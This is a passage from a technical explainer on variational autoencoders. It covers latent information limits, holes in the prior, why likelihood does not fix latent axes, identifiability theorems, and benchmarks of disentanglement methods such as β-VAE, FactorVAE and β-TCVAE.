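The mutual information cannot exceed $\log N$, the amount needed to identify one image exactly. For the 60,000 MNIST training images that is 11.0 nats. Hoffman and Johnson trained VAEs of three sizes on black-and-white MNIST and estimated each part, in nats per image:

| Latent dimensions | Lower bound | Average KL term | Mutual information | Divergence from the prior |
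|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −129.63 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −88.95 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | −87.45 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

With two dimensions, a code has 3.8 nats too little information to identify its image. Since $e^{3.8}$ is about 45, a typical code could correspond to roughly 45 training images, and the decoder has to average over them. With ten dimensions the shortfall is 0.18 nats, equivalent to about 1.2 images, so there is almost nothing to average. The averaging that makes printed maps look fluid is therefore strongest in the small models that people can print.

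A code that carried the same 7.2 nats about the 1,965 frames of the face video would narrow down the frame it came from to one or two candidates. This comparison is rough because Kingma and Welling did not measure how much information the face model's code carries, and that model uses a different decoder.

### Holes in the prior

Rezende and Viola point out that the lower bound leaves the decoder unconstrained in holes, where the prior density is high but almost no data are encoded. Every density in the weighted average is close to zero there, so the decoder's output depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned elsewhere.

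The two-dimensional model in Hoffman and Johnson's table has a divergence of only 0.21 nats, but even a divergence this small is compatible with visible gaps. If the codes filled part of the prior evenly and left the rest empty, 0.21 nats would correspond to an empty part holding 19 per cent of the prior's probability. *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* reports such gaps in its own two-dimensional MNIST model, including some near the centre of the plane.

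The same work tests what the decoder generates from these holes. It ranks points by how much the prior density exceeds the density of encoded test images, then decodes 64 points chosen at random from the top 2,000. The images look about as good as ordinary random samples. So a hole need not produce a bad image, at least with a simple dataset and a two-dimensional latent space, where the gaps are narrow and a smooth decoder can bridge them. The work notes that MNIST is too simple for this result to dismiss the concern about holes.

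In a larger model with ten dimensions, the average KL term is 19.17 nats and the mutual information cannot exceed 11.0, so at least 8.17 nats must be divergence from the prior. The measured divergence was 8.35. Most of it probably reflects small spaces between the codes of individual training images, which more training images would partly fill, and little of it need come from large regions that the data avoid. Hoffman and Johnson conclude instead that the prior is too rigid and that priors with several peaks might fit the encoded data better.

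Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, measured much larger divergences on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The divergence was 44.7 nats with one type of decoder and 256.7 with another that reconstructs better. The same cap applies, so these numbers are also a poor measure of how bad the generated images are. More flexible posteriors did not improve the match.

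Rosca and colleagues provide better evidence. They deliberately drew codes that were probable under the prior but improbable under the aggregated posterior. From these codes, the decoder generated thickened strokes on coloured digits and strong white backgrounds on CIFAR-10 and photographs of celebrities. The codes were scattered throughout the prior, so avoiding the outer edge of the latent space would not have excluded them. For both sets of photographs, the lower bound on likelihood was even higher for these images than for real ones.

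Increasing the weight of the KL term closes the holes but worsens reconstruction. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) reports that a very high weight makes the aggregated posterior match the prior almost exactly, but that the generated images are then poor because the model no longer reconstructs well.

### Dimensions that training leaves unused

Kingma and Welling compared latent spaces of several sizes and found that superfluous latent variables did not cause more overfitting. They attribute this to the regularising effect of the lower bound. In an ordinary autoencoder an extra dimension is free, so the networks can use it to memorise detail. In a VAE, it becomes inactive unless it improves reconstruction by more than its KL penalty. (For linear models, there is an exact threshold at which a dimension becomes worth using.)

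*Morphing Faces* is an interactive demonstration built on a VAE with 400 latent dimensions. Moving the mouse changes two dimensions at a time, which alters the lighting, features or expression of the face on the screen. According to its documentation, most of the 400 dimensions "don't do much" as a consequence of training, and users can choose among the 29 most interesting. The demonstration's makers selected these 29, so the number is only a rough guide to how many dimensions the model uses. Rosca and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of coloured digits with 1,000 latent dimensions, most of which had a KL term close to zero.

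A dimension can also become inactive when the data contain variation it could record. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains that if a decoder is powerful enough to model the images without a code, the code adds nothing, so the best posterior equals the prior in every dimension. The small decoders of 2014 were far from able to do this, because they output each pixel independently given the code.

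### What happens to factors that do not fit

Two dimensions are too few to encode handwritten digits well. In Hoffman and Johnson's models, going from two to ten dimensions raised the lower bound by 40.7 nats per image, while going from ten to twenty added only 1.5. The two-dimensional code carries 7.2 nats of information per image. Identifying the digit takes up at most 2.3 of them, and the rest must cover slant, thickness, size and shape.

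According to Kalinin, training may drop a factor that has no dimension of its own, mix it with another factor, or fold it into a dimension already in use. In a folded map of Frey's face, one axis might show the head turning from left to right with a neutral expression, then turning back from right to left with a smile. The axis would carry both head rotation and expression, but a viewer who saw only its first half would think it showed only head rotation.

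In Kalinin's idealised calculations, folding becomes worthwhile once the extra factor is strong enough, and the best number of folds increases with its strength. Ordinary training rarely produces these arrangements. When he trained VAEs with two latent dimensions on data with three independent synthetic factors, the third factor usually disappeared or mixed with the other two, and folded paths appeared only occasionally.

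The decoder averages over any factor the code drops, so that factor still affects the picture. If the code for a 1 does not include stroke thickness, the best output is an average of thick and thin strokes, with a bright core and grey edges.

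## Why the fit to the data does not fix the axes

A perfectly trained face model might have one latent dimension that turns the head and another that widens the smile. Rotating its codes by 45 degrees gives a second model that fits the photographs equally well. There are infinitely many such models, and even unlimited photographs would not show which has the right axes.

### Turning the plane by 45 degrees

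Call the perfect model's decoder $g$. To build the second model, turn every code anticlockwise by 45 degrees,

$$z' = Mz, \qquad M = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and use the decoder $g'(z') = g(M^{\top}z')$, which turns the code back before drawing the face. The prior density of a code depends only on its distance from the origin. Turning the plane leaves that distance alone, so the new codes have the same distribution as the old ones:

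$$\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-\frac12\|M^{\top}z'\|^2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-\frac12\|z'\|^2}.$$

Only the axes change. Moving one unit along the new first axis changes the old codes by $(0.71, -0.71)$, so the head turns to the right and the smile fades. Moving one unit along the new second axis changes them by $(0.71, 0.71)$, so the head turns to the right by the same amount and the smile widens.

The second decoder needs no extra capacity. Its first layer uses the weights $WM^{\top}$ instead of $W$, and everything after that layer stays the same. The sum of the squared weights is also unchanged, so the mild penalty on large weights that Kingma and Welling used is equal for both decoders.

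*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2019), co-written by Kingma, uses this rotation to show that ordinary VAEs are not identifiable. It concludes that only the distribution over images is guaranteed to be meaningful after training, and that the other distributions the model learns are "generally, quite meaningless".

Swapping the two sliders or reversing either one does no harm, so a two-dimensional code has eight equivalent versions, from two orders and four choices of direction. A slider may also measure head angle on a scale other than degrees, even an unevenly stretched one, and still track nothing else. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, allow for these changes in their definition of identifiability, which requires that whenever two permitted models generate the same data,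 their codes differ only by a transformation from an agreed list. The list usually includes reordering, sign changes and rescaling, but not a 45-degree rotation, because that mixes the factors.

### A curved case

The second model's axes are straight lines in the old plane, but another model with the same fit can have curved axes there. Suppose we rotate each point by an angle that grows with its distance $r$ from the origin, say $\pi r/2$. The point $(1, 0)$ turns by 90 degrees to $(0, 1)$, and the point $(2, 0)$ turns by 180 degrees to $(-2, 0)$. Each circle around the origin rotates onto itself, and the prior density is constant on each circle, so the standard Gaussian is again unchanged. A decoder that first undoes the twist generates the same images as before.

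A straight traversal in one model is now a spiral in the other. The table follows the new model's first slider from 0 to 3, with its second slider at 0, and gives the head and smile settings of the original model that produce the same faces:

| New first slider | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | −1.06 | −2 | −1.77 | 0 |
| Smile | 0 | −0.35 | −1 | −1.06 | 0 | 1.77 | 3 |

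Across a row of pictures, the head could turn slightly right, then far to the left, then back to the front, while the mouth goes from neutral to a frown to a broad smile. The pictures would still change gradually.

The twist can also affect just part of the plane. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) constructs a map that preserves a uniform distribution, moves points inside a disk and leaves those outside it fixed. For the Gaussian, one could let the angle of rotation shrink to zero at $r = 1$ and stay zero beyond it. The axes would then be mixed only inside that circle, and 61 per cent of the prior lies outside it.

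### Independent components

The 45-degree turn leaves the prior unchanged because the Gaussian is round. Independent variables that are not Gaussian lack this symmetry, a result that *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) traces to Maxwell. For example, if the prior is uniform on a square, a 45-degree turn stands the square on its corner. The two coordinates are then no longer independent, because an extreme value of one restricts the other to a narrow range.

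Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent signals from observed mixtures of them, as when several microphones each record several voices. If the mixing is linear and invertible, and at most one signal is Gaussian, ICA can recover the signals up to order, sign and scale. A standard VAE makes every latent dimension Gaussian, a case that linear ICA has to exclude.

A different prior would not fix the axes while the decoder can be any smooth, reversible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if nothing restricts the mixing function, there are always infinitely many ways to write the data as a function of independent components.

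Images of just two pixels are enough to see why. Take the left pixel's brightness as the first component. For the second, take the right pixel's rank among all images with the same left-pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$u = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

These ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the left pixel's brightness, so the second component is independent of the first. Together the two components determine both pixels. Starting from the right pixel, or from any reversible mixture of the two pixels, gives a different independent pair. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, since any observed variable can be taken as an independent component. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), Darmois published such a construction in 1952.

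The construction treats the images as separate draws whose order carries no information. It works on latent codes as well as on pixels, so having far more pixels than codes does not rule it out.

### The impossibility theorem

The result most often cited against unsupervised disentanglement comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, who also trained more than 12,000 models to see what happens in practice. Their theorem assumes at least two latent variables that are independent and have a probability density. It then states that there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ from the latent space to itself such that

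- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and
- every coordinate of $f(z)$ changes when any single coordinate of $z$ changes, at almost every point.

The proof extends the Gaussian rotation to other priors. Each coordinate first passes through its own cumulative distribution function (CDF), which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then through the inverse CDF of the standard Gaussian. Multiplying the resulting Gaussian codes by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, then undoing the first two steps, gives codes with the original distribution. Every output depends on every input, because each rate of change is an entry of the matrix multiplied by nonzero slopes. Locatello and colleagues give a recipe that yields a suitable matrix for each number between 0 and 0.5, so there are infinitely many such functions.

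For a uniform prior on the unit square, the inverse Gaussian CDF maps the point $(0.84, 0.50)$ to $(1, 0)$, a 45-degree turn moves it to $(0.71, 0.71)$, and the Gaussian CDF maps it back into the square at $(0.76, 0.76)$. Kingma and Welling spaced their pictures evenly on the unit square, so a printed map would change in the same way. A face at $(0.84, 0.50)$ on the first model's page would appear at $(0.76, 0.76)$ on the rotated model's page, and the straight rows of the first page would be curves on the second.

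Suppose a method finds a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$. Another generative model, with factors $f(z)$, produces the same images, but the code is completely entangled with respect to those factors. A method that receives only images cannot find a code that is disentangled with respect to both sets of factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not help.

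The theorem covers only independent latent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to others. Khemakhem and colleagues use the 1999 result to extend it. They transform codes with any distribution into independent Gaussians, rotate them and transform them back. Changing the shape of the prior therefore does not fix the axes as long as the model uses the same prior for every image.

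### A prior that depends on something observed

Khemakhem and colleagues make the model identifiable by giving it a second observation $u$ for each image, such as its time, class or recording conditions. The prior becomes $p(z|u)$. The latent dimensions are independent given $u$, but their distributions change with $u$. The decoder is the same for every $u$.

In one of their examples, two latent variables have mean 0 and variances $u$ and $u^2$. At $u = 1$ both variances are 1, so the cloud of codes is round and nobody could detect a rotation. At $u = 2$ the variances are 2 and 4, and the cloud is an ellipse lined up with the axes. A 45-degree rotation tilts the ellipse and gives the two coordinates a correlation of −0.33, which breaks the assumption that they are independent given $u$. The decoder cannot compensate for the rotation, because it must be the same at every value of $u$. The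 spiral is ruled out as well, because it would bend the ellipse.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- No two codes produce the same noise-free image.
- The image is the decoder's output plus independent noise of a kind, such as Gaussian noise, whose effect on the distribution one can mathematically remove.
- Given $u$, each latent dimension follows a distribution from a standard family (the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian).
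- The prior changes enough with $u$. For two Gaussian dimensions whose means and variances both vary, there must be at least five values of $u$ at which the parameters change in sufficiently different ways.

If some further smoothness conditions hold, the learned dimensions then match the true ones, except that their order may differ and each may be rescaled separately, by amounts that can vary along its length.

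Changing only the means of the Gaussian variables from class to class does not fix the axes. If each class has a round cloud of codes with the same width, rotating the whole arrangement leaves every cloud round. A digit label that set only the centre of each digit's codes would therefore leave the axes as ambiguous as before.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five sources, divided into 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each, with the segment number as $u$. After pairing each learned dimension with the source it matched best, they found an average correlation above 0.95. A plain VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources. The data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, so this is evidence that training can find the solution when the theory applies, but it is little evidence about photographs. The published version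 also extended the theorem to discrete data, but a later correction withdrew that extension because of an error in the proof. The theorem therefore does not cover a digit model with black-and-white pixels, although experiments suggest that the method can work there too.

The order of the frames in Frey's video could serve as $u$. If he mostly turned his head in one stretch and mostly pulled faces in another, the variances of head angle and expression would change at different rates, as in the example. But the two would also have to be independent within each stretch, which is a strong assumption for someone improvising in front of a camera. The 2014 model used neither the order nor any other side information.

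### Factors that act on different pixels

The alternative is to restrict the decoder, but not every restriction works. Buchholz and colleagues prove that a decoder that preserves volumes is still unidentifiable, while one that preserves angles is identifiable under mild conditions on the prior, provided at most one factor is Gaussian.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) drops the requirement that factors be statistically independent and instead constrains how each one acts on the image. In the simplest version, no two factors affect the same pixel at the same time. For example, in a scene with a lamp on the left and a ball on the right, one factor might set the lamp's brightness and the other the ball's height. The decoder's Jacobian has a row for each pixel and a column for each factor, so no row has two nonzero entries. If the latent axes are rotated by 45 degrees,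 each latent coordinate changes both the lamp and the ball, and some rows then have two nonzero entries. The condition therefore rules out the rotated model, even if the ball is always high when the lamp is bright.

The theorem requires that the true factors act on separate pixels from one another, that the learned dimensions do too, and that there are equally many of each. Both decoders must be smooth and locally reversible, and the learned one must be able to produce every image in the data. A factor made up of several numbers must not split into smaller parts that act on separate pixels. Under these conditions, the learned dimensions match the true factors near each point, up to order and a reversible change within each factor. Matthes and colleagues extend the match to the whole latent space by adding conditions on its shape, which hold if, for example, the factors can take any combination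 of values within a convex region.

A second version allows for shadows and partial occlusion by letting two factors affect some of the same pixels, as long as each also affects pixels that the other does not. It places stricter conditions on the learned decoder, whose Jacobian may have no more nonzero entries than the true decoder's. When a learned slider moves several factors at once, their effects on a pixel must also not cancel exactly. If the lamp affects 300 pixels and the ball 200, with 50 in common, the true Jacobian has 500 nonzero entries. Two learned sliders that each moved both the lamp and the ball would give 900, because each would affect all 450 pixels.

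Faces are a poor fit for either version. Since turning the head moves nearly every edge, the pixels that respond to expression are probably almost all among those that respond to turning. Neither theorem would then apply, even to a model trained to meet its conditions. (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replace separate pixels with effects at right angles to each other, a condition that overlapping factors can meet.)

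### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility theorem compares only distributions of images, but a VAE's training objective also depends on the encoder. The VAE maximises the lower bound, which equals $\log p(x)$ minus the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the exact posterior. Two models that generate the same distribution of images have the same $\log p(x)$, but their bounds can differ, because the encoder can produce only certain shapes of distribution, and one model's exact posteriors may be closer to those shapes than the other's.

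At a distance of 2 from the origin, the spiral turns a small round patch of codes into a sliver about 12 times as long as it is wide, and it bends larger patches. If the original model's exact posteriors were round, a Gaussian encoder could match them well but would have trouble matching the spiral model's. The spiral decoder also has to learn a much more complicated function. A rotation makes the decoder's task no harder and leaves the shape of every patch unchanged, so an encoder with freely correlated noise would fit every orientation equally well, while a diagonal posterior can fit some better than others.

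An encoder flexible enough to match every exact posterior would remove these differences, and all the equivalent models would score the same. Khemakhem and colleagues assume such flexibility in their proof that their method recovers the true factors. They can do so because their varying prior already determines the axes. An ordinary VAE has no such prior, so any systematic bias toward one set of axes must come from the limits of its networks and the way it is trained. Locatello and colleagues accept that such biases may lead to disentangled codes in practice. They add that the bias must also suit the data, since a model can consistently learn the same wrong orientation.

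Goodness of fit is therefore no evidence for the names on the axes of the face map. Even if Kingma and Welling had reported a perfect likelihood for the two-dimensional face model, a model with rotated codes, in which every row of the map mixed turning with smiling, would have had the same likelihood. The two codes are independent under the prior in both models, so the textbook's phrase "two independent factors of variation" would describe either one equally well. If head rotation does run along the horizontal axis of the printed map, the photographs alone did not determine that. Either the encoder and the training procedure favoured that orientation, or this run happened to land near it.

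## Tests on images whose true factors are known

Training might still tend to find the right axes, even though fitting the data does not require it. To see how often that happens, one must compare each latent dimension with each factor, which requires images whose factors are recorded. Frey's video has no such record, and most of the evidence comes from computer-generated images of simple objects.

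### Images generated from a list of settings

dSprites, probably the most widely used set, has 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. A program drew one image for every combination of the 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. 3D Shapes, also written 3DShapes or Shapes3D, has 480,000 colour images of an object in a room. It covers every combination of 4 object shapes, 8 sizes, 15 viewing angles and 10 colours each for the floor, the wall and the object.

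Every combination of factors occurs exactly once, so the factors are perfectly independent, which is almost never true of real image collections. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, used both sets and concede that a definition with one latent dimension per independent factor suits such data better than most realistic data. Even in dSprites, orientation is an awkward factor, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and you can't tell from its image which of four orientations the program used.

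### Two scores for a code

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor $v_k$, one estimates how much information each latent dimension carries about it and divides by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, the information needed to specify its value. A result of 1 means that the dimension determines the factor completely. The gap is the lead of the most informative dimension over the runner-up, and MIG is the average gap over the $K$ factors:

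$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j(k)} I(z_j;v_k)\Big),$$

where $j(k)$ is the most informative dimension for factor $k$.

The disentanglement part of DCI, the framework of Eastwood and Williams, starts from the latent dimensions instead. One trains a predictor for each factor on the codes and records how heavily it relies on each dimension. Let $P_{jk}$ be the share of dimension $j$'s total importance that belongs to factor $k$. The dimension's score is

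$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k} P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk},$$

which is 1 if all its importance belongs to one factor and 0 if the importance is spread evenly. The overall score is an average in which more important dimensions count for more, so inactive ones have no effect.

The table below gives both scores for four codes of the two-factor face. Each cell lists the normalised information in sliders 1, 2 and 3, and for simplicity the same numbers serve as importances.

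| Code | Head angle | Smile | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly aligned | 0.8, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.8, 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head angle recorded twice | 0.8, 0, 0.8 | 0, 0.8, 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Both factors folded into one slider | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, slider 1 has importance shares of 0.89 and 0.11. Their entropy to base 2 is 0.50, so $D_1 = 1 - 0.50 = 0.50$. Slider 2 has the same shares in reverse order, so $D_2$ is also 0.50.

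The last row is the folded map, with head angle and smile on one axis. That axis determines both factors and no other axis carries any information about them, so the MIG score is perfect even though the axis mixes them. The DCI score is therefore the better test of a claim that an axis shows only rotation.

Many of the results below use two older scores. Both hold one factor fixed, let the others vary, and use a classifier to identify the fixed factor from the codes. The β-VAE score uses a linear classifier, and Kim and Mnih show a model that ignores orientation and still gets 100 per cent. Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, prevents this by using only the latent dimension that varies least.

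### Penalties on dependent codes

*Beta-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) changes the plain VAE only by multiplying the KL term by a factor β greater than 1. According to Burgess and colleagues, this reduces the code's capacity and favours codes with independent dimensions.

Chen and colleagues explain the second effect by splitting the average KL term further than Hoffman and Johnson did. The divergence of the aggregated posterior from the prior has two parts, so the whole term becomes

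$$I(n;z) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The middle part, the *total correlation*, measures how far the latent dimensions are from being independent over the whole dataset, and is zero only if they are independent. For Gaussian codes with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives it as $\tfrac12\left(\log\prod_j\Sigma_{jj} - \log\det\Sigma\right)$. Two dimensions with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 have a total correlation of $-\tfrac12\log(1-0.64)$, or 0.51 nats.

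Write $I$ for the information, $TC$ for the total correlation and $D$ for the remaining sum. The methods then differ only in what they subtract from the reconstruction term:

| Method | Subtracted from reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Plain VAE | $I + TC + D$ |
| β-VAE | $\beta\,(I + TC + D)$ |
| FactorVAE | $I + (1+\gamma)\,TC + D$ |
| β-TCVAE | $I + \beta\,TC + D$ |

A large β in β-VAE also penalises the information that the decoder needs, so reconstructions get worse. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE and Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE avoid this by penalising only total correlation more heavily. Their objectives are the same when β equals 1 + γ. Computing total correlation exactly would take a pass through the whole dataset for every update, so both methods estimate it, and both estimates are biased. FactorVAE trains a third network to tell real codes from codes whose entries have been shuffled between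 images, while β-TCVAE computes its estimate from each batch.

Total correlation is zero for a round Gaussian cloud in every orientation, so it cannot detect a 45-degree rotation. It is also zero for a code that ignores the images, so Kim and Mnih call a low value necessary but not sufficient. Simon and colleagues add that normalising flows, reversible networks that turn images into Gaussian codes, have the same total-correlation penalty in their training objective but do not generally disentangle. Something else in the VAE must be helping, and their evidence suggests it is the diagonal posterior.

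### What the new methods claimed

Higgins and colleagues reported that β-VAE clearly outperformed every method they compared it with, including the plain VAE. They suggested choosing β with weakly labelled data or, if there is none, by inspecting the images. Choosing by inspection is a modest form of supervision, because the person must already know how the images should change when one latent variable is varied.

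Kim and Mnih found that FactorVAE scored much higher than the plain VAE on dSprites, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Its best average FactorVAE score over ten seeds was about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE at about the same reconstruction error. Both methods captured position and size but had trouble with orientation and shape. On 3D Shapes, the best runs of both reached a perfect 1.00, although across many seeds both had difficulty separating shape from size.

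Chen and colleagues trained β-TCVAE from many random starting points and found that lower total correlation went with higher MIG. Its median run scored higher than any rival's, but runs in the worse half could still score poorly. On a set of rendered faces, even β-TCVAE's low outliers scored higher than the median plain VAE.

Simon and colleagues recently repeated the comparison with ten seeds per method:

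| | MIG, dSprites | DCI, dSprites | MIG, 3D Shapes | DCI, 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.53 ± 0.30 |
| FactorVAE | 0.16 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 0.30 ± 0.13 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.18 ± 0.07 | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.29 ± 0.24 | 0.65 ± 0.30 |

These numbers are low, given that both the methods and the data were designed for this purpose. The results also depend heavily on the choice of score. On 3D Shapes, the β-VAEs average 0.23 on MIG but 0.97 on the β-VAE score, so a reader who saw only the second figure would think the problem was nearly solved.

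### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues ran a much larger comparison alongside their impossibility theorem. They trained β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and three related methods, each at six penalty strengths, with 50 seeds, on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 combinations. The datasets were dSprites, three variants with coloured shapes or busier backgrounds, 3D Shapes, and separate sets of rendered cars and photographed toys. Every model had the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions. The team computed six scores for each model, including MIG and DCI disentanglement.

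They then tried to predict the scores from the way each model was trained. Knowing the method explained 37 per cent of the variance on average. Knowing the method and the penalty strength explained 59 per cent. The other 41 per cent came from the seed, which is to say from luck. A lucky run at a bad setting often beat an unlucky run at a good one, and no method was consistently best. (They fixed the six strengths in advance, so some method might have done better with finer tuning.)

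As intended, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell as the penalty rose. But people normally use the encoder's mean as the code, without the noise, and the total correlation of the means generally rose. Locatello and colleagues do not settle on a reason. Nearly inactive dimensions could produce this pattern. For example, if the means of two dimensions are perfectly correlated but each has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and independent noise brings the variance of each sampled dimension to 1, the sampled codes have a correlation of just 0.01.

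Luck would matter less if one could recognise the lucky runs. Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, the KL term, the lower bound or total correlation could identify them without labels, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing the method and strength on a dataset with labels and carrying that choice over to a new seed. The table shows how often the choice did at least as well as a randomly picked model:

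| | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Another score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Chance would give about 50 per cent. The 80.7 per cent figure does not help someone without labels, because reaching it requires labels for the same dataset. The procedure also selects only a setting, so the result still depends on the random seed.

The random seed had a large effect in the study, so it is risky to interpret the axes of a single map. All the study's models were larger than the one behind the Frey face map, and less can go wrong with two latent dimensions than with ten. Still, it would be surprising if the seed made no difference to the Frey face axes.

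### Choosing runs by agreement

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) replied in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* that one can find good runs without labels by comparing runs with each other. They assume that disentangled codes differ only in the order and direction of their latent variables, while entangled codes also differ in other ways.

Their method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), trains the same model from many seeds and gives each pair of runs the same images. For every latent dimension that is not inactive, it measures the similarity to each dimension of the other run, ignoring signs. It then squares the largest similarity and divides by the sum of them all. A slider that matches one slider perfectly and no other gets 1. If the second run is turned by 45 degrees, the slider has a correlation of 0.71 with each of two sliders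 and gets $0.5/1.41$, or 0.35. The pair's score is the average over the dimensions of both runs, and a run's final score is the median over its pairs. (The version that worked slightly better uses regression weights in place of correlations.)

Duan and colleagues evaluated 5,400 models, many of them from the study by Locatello and colleagues. The UDR ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with four scores that need labels, or 0.60 when the comparisons included runs with different settings. These correlations were almost as high as the correlation of the four scores with one another, which was 0.67. In one test, increasing the number of comparisons per run from five to 45 raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.61.

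UDR partly solves the selection problem. With a rank correlation of 0.54, a mediocre run can still rank near the top. The method cannot detect a lone good run among bad ones, and it often ranks a model higher for leaving some factors out. However, label-based scores have a bias that UDR lacks. If the labels give an object's colour as hue and saturation, a code that stores red, green and blue scores lower, although it may be just as sensible.

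Plain VAEs (β = 1) scored low, as Duan and colleagues expected. If the same holds for small models of faces, a second seed would have given the face map noticeably different axes. Checking this would take little compute, since half a dozen seeds would probably be enough.

However, high agreement between training runs would not show that the axes match the true factors. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call a model *statistically* identifiable if every training run arrives at the same code, and *structurally* identifiable if that code matches the factors that produced the data.

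### Factors that vary together

Correlated factors are a likely cause of shared errors. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models on altered versions of the standard datasets. In one version of 3D Shapes, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was proportional to

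$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\text{size}-\text{angle})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

so a small $\sigma$ means a strong correlation. They measured how hard it was to separate two factors in the code, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. The second column below follows from the formula.

| $\sigma$ | Likeliest combination against least likely | Size and angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
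| 0.2 | 270,000 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 23 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 1 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Under the two stronger correlations, two latent dimensions typically each encoded both factors. One followed the correlation, so the object grew as the view turned, and the other captured departures from it. The effect was weaker on the other datasets. In dSprites, the score for orientation and horizontal position rose only from 0.11 to 0.17.

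Chen and colleagues had earlier reached a more optimistic conclusion using rendered faces with correlated pose angles. β-TCVAE could still find the right factors, though less often. Their most likely combination of angles was only four times as likely as the least likely one. This puts their test near the weak-correlation end of the table, so the two results are compatible.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the mixing. Because a VAE's prior makes its latent dimensions independent, a model with one slider for head angle and another for smile would generate all their combinations, including ones that are rare or missing in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the factors are dependent, a model with an independent prior can match the data distribution exactly *only if* its code is entangled. (They assume that some smooth, reversible map turns the true factors into codes that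 follow the prior.)

So the likelihood is the same for both orientations when the factors are independent, and higher for the wrong one when they are not. Suppose head angle and smile are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the decoder is reversible and free of noise. A model with one slider for each factor then loses 0.51 nats of log-likelihood per image, which equals the total correlation of the factors. A model whose sliders follow the factors' sum and difference loses nothing, because those two quantities are independent, but moving its first slider both turns the head and widens the smile.

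In a short video of one man, pose and expression are likely to be somewhat dependent. If Frey smiled more the further he turned to one side, the sum-and-difference model would fit his video better than the model that represents pose and expression separately. If he smiled mainly while facing the camera, the two would be dependent but not linearly correlated, a case that Träuble and colleagues did not test.

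The decoder generalised even though the latent axes were entangled. One model, trained on images in which size and angle were strongly correlated, could reconstruct large objects at small angles, a combination that effectively never occurred in training. Its codes for these images extended the slanted grid formed by the codes for the training images. A latent space can therefore represent both factors, and extend to new combinations of them, even when neither axis corresponds to a single factor.

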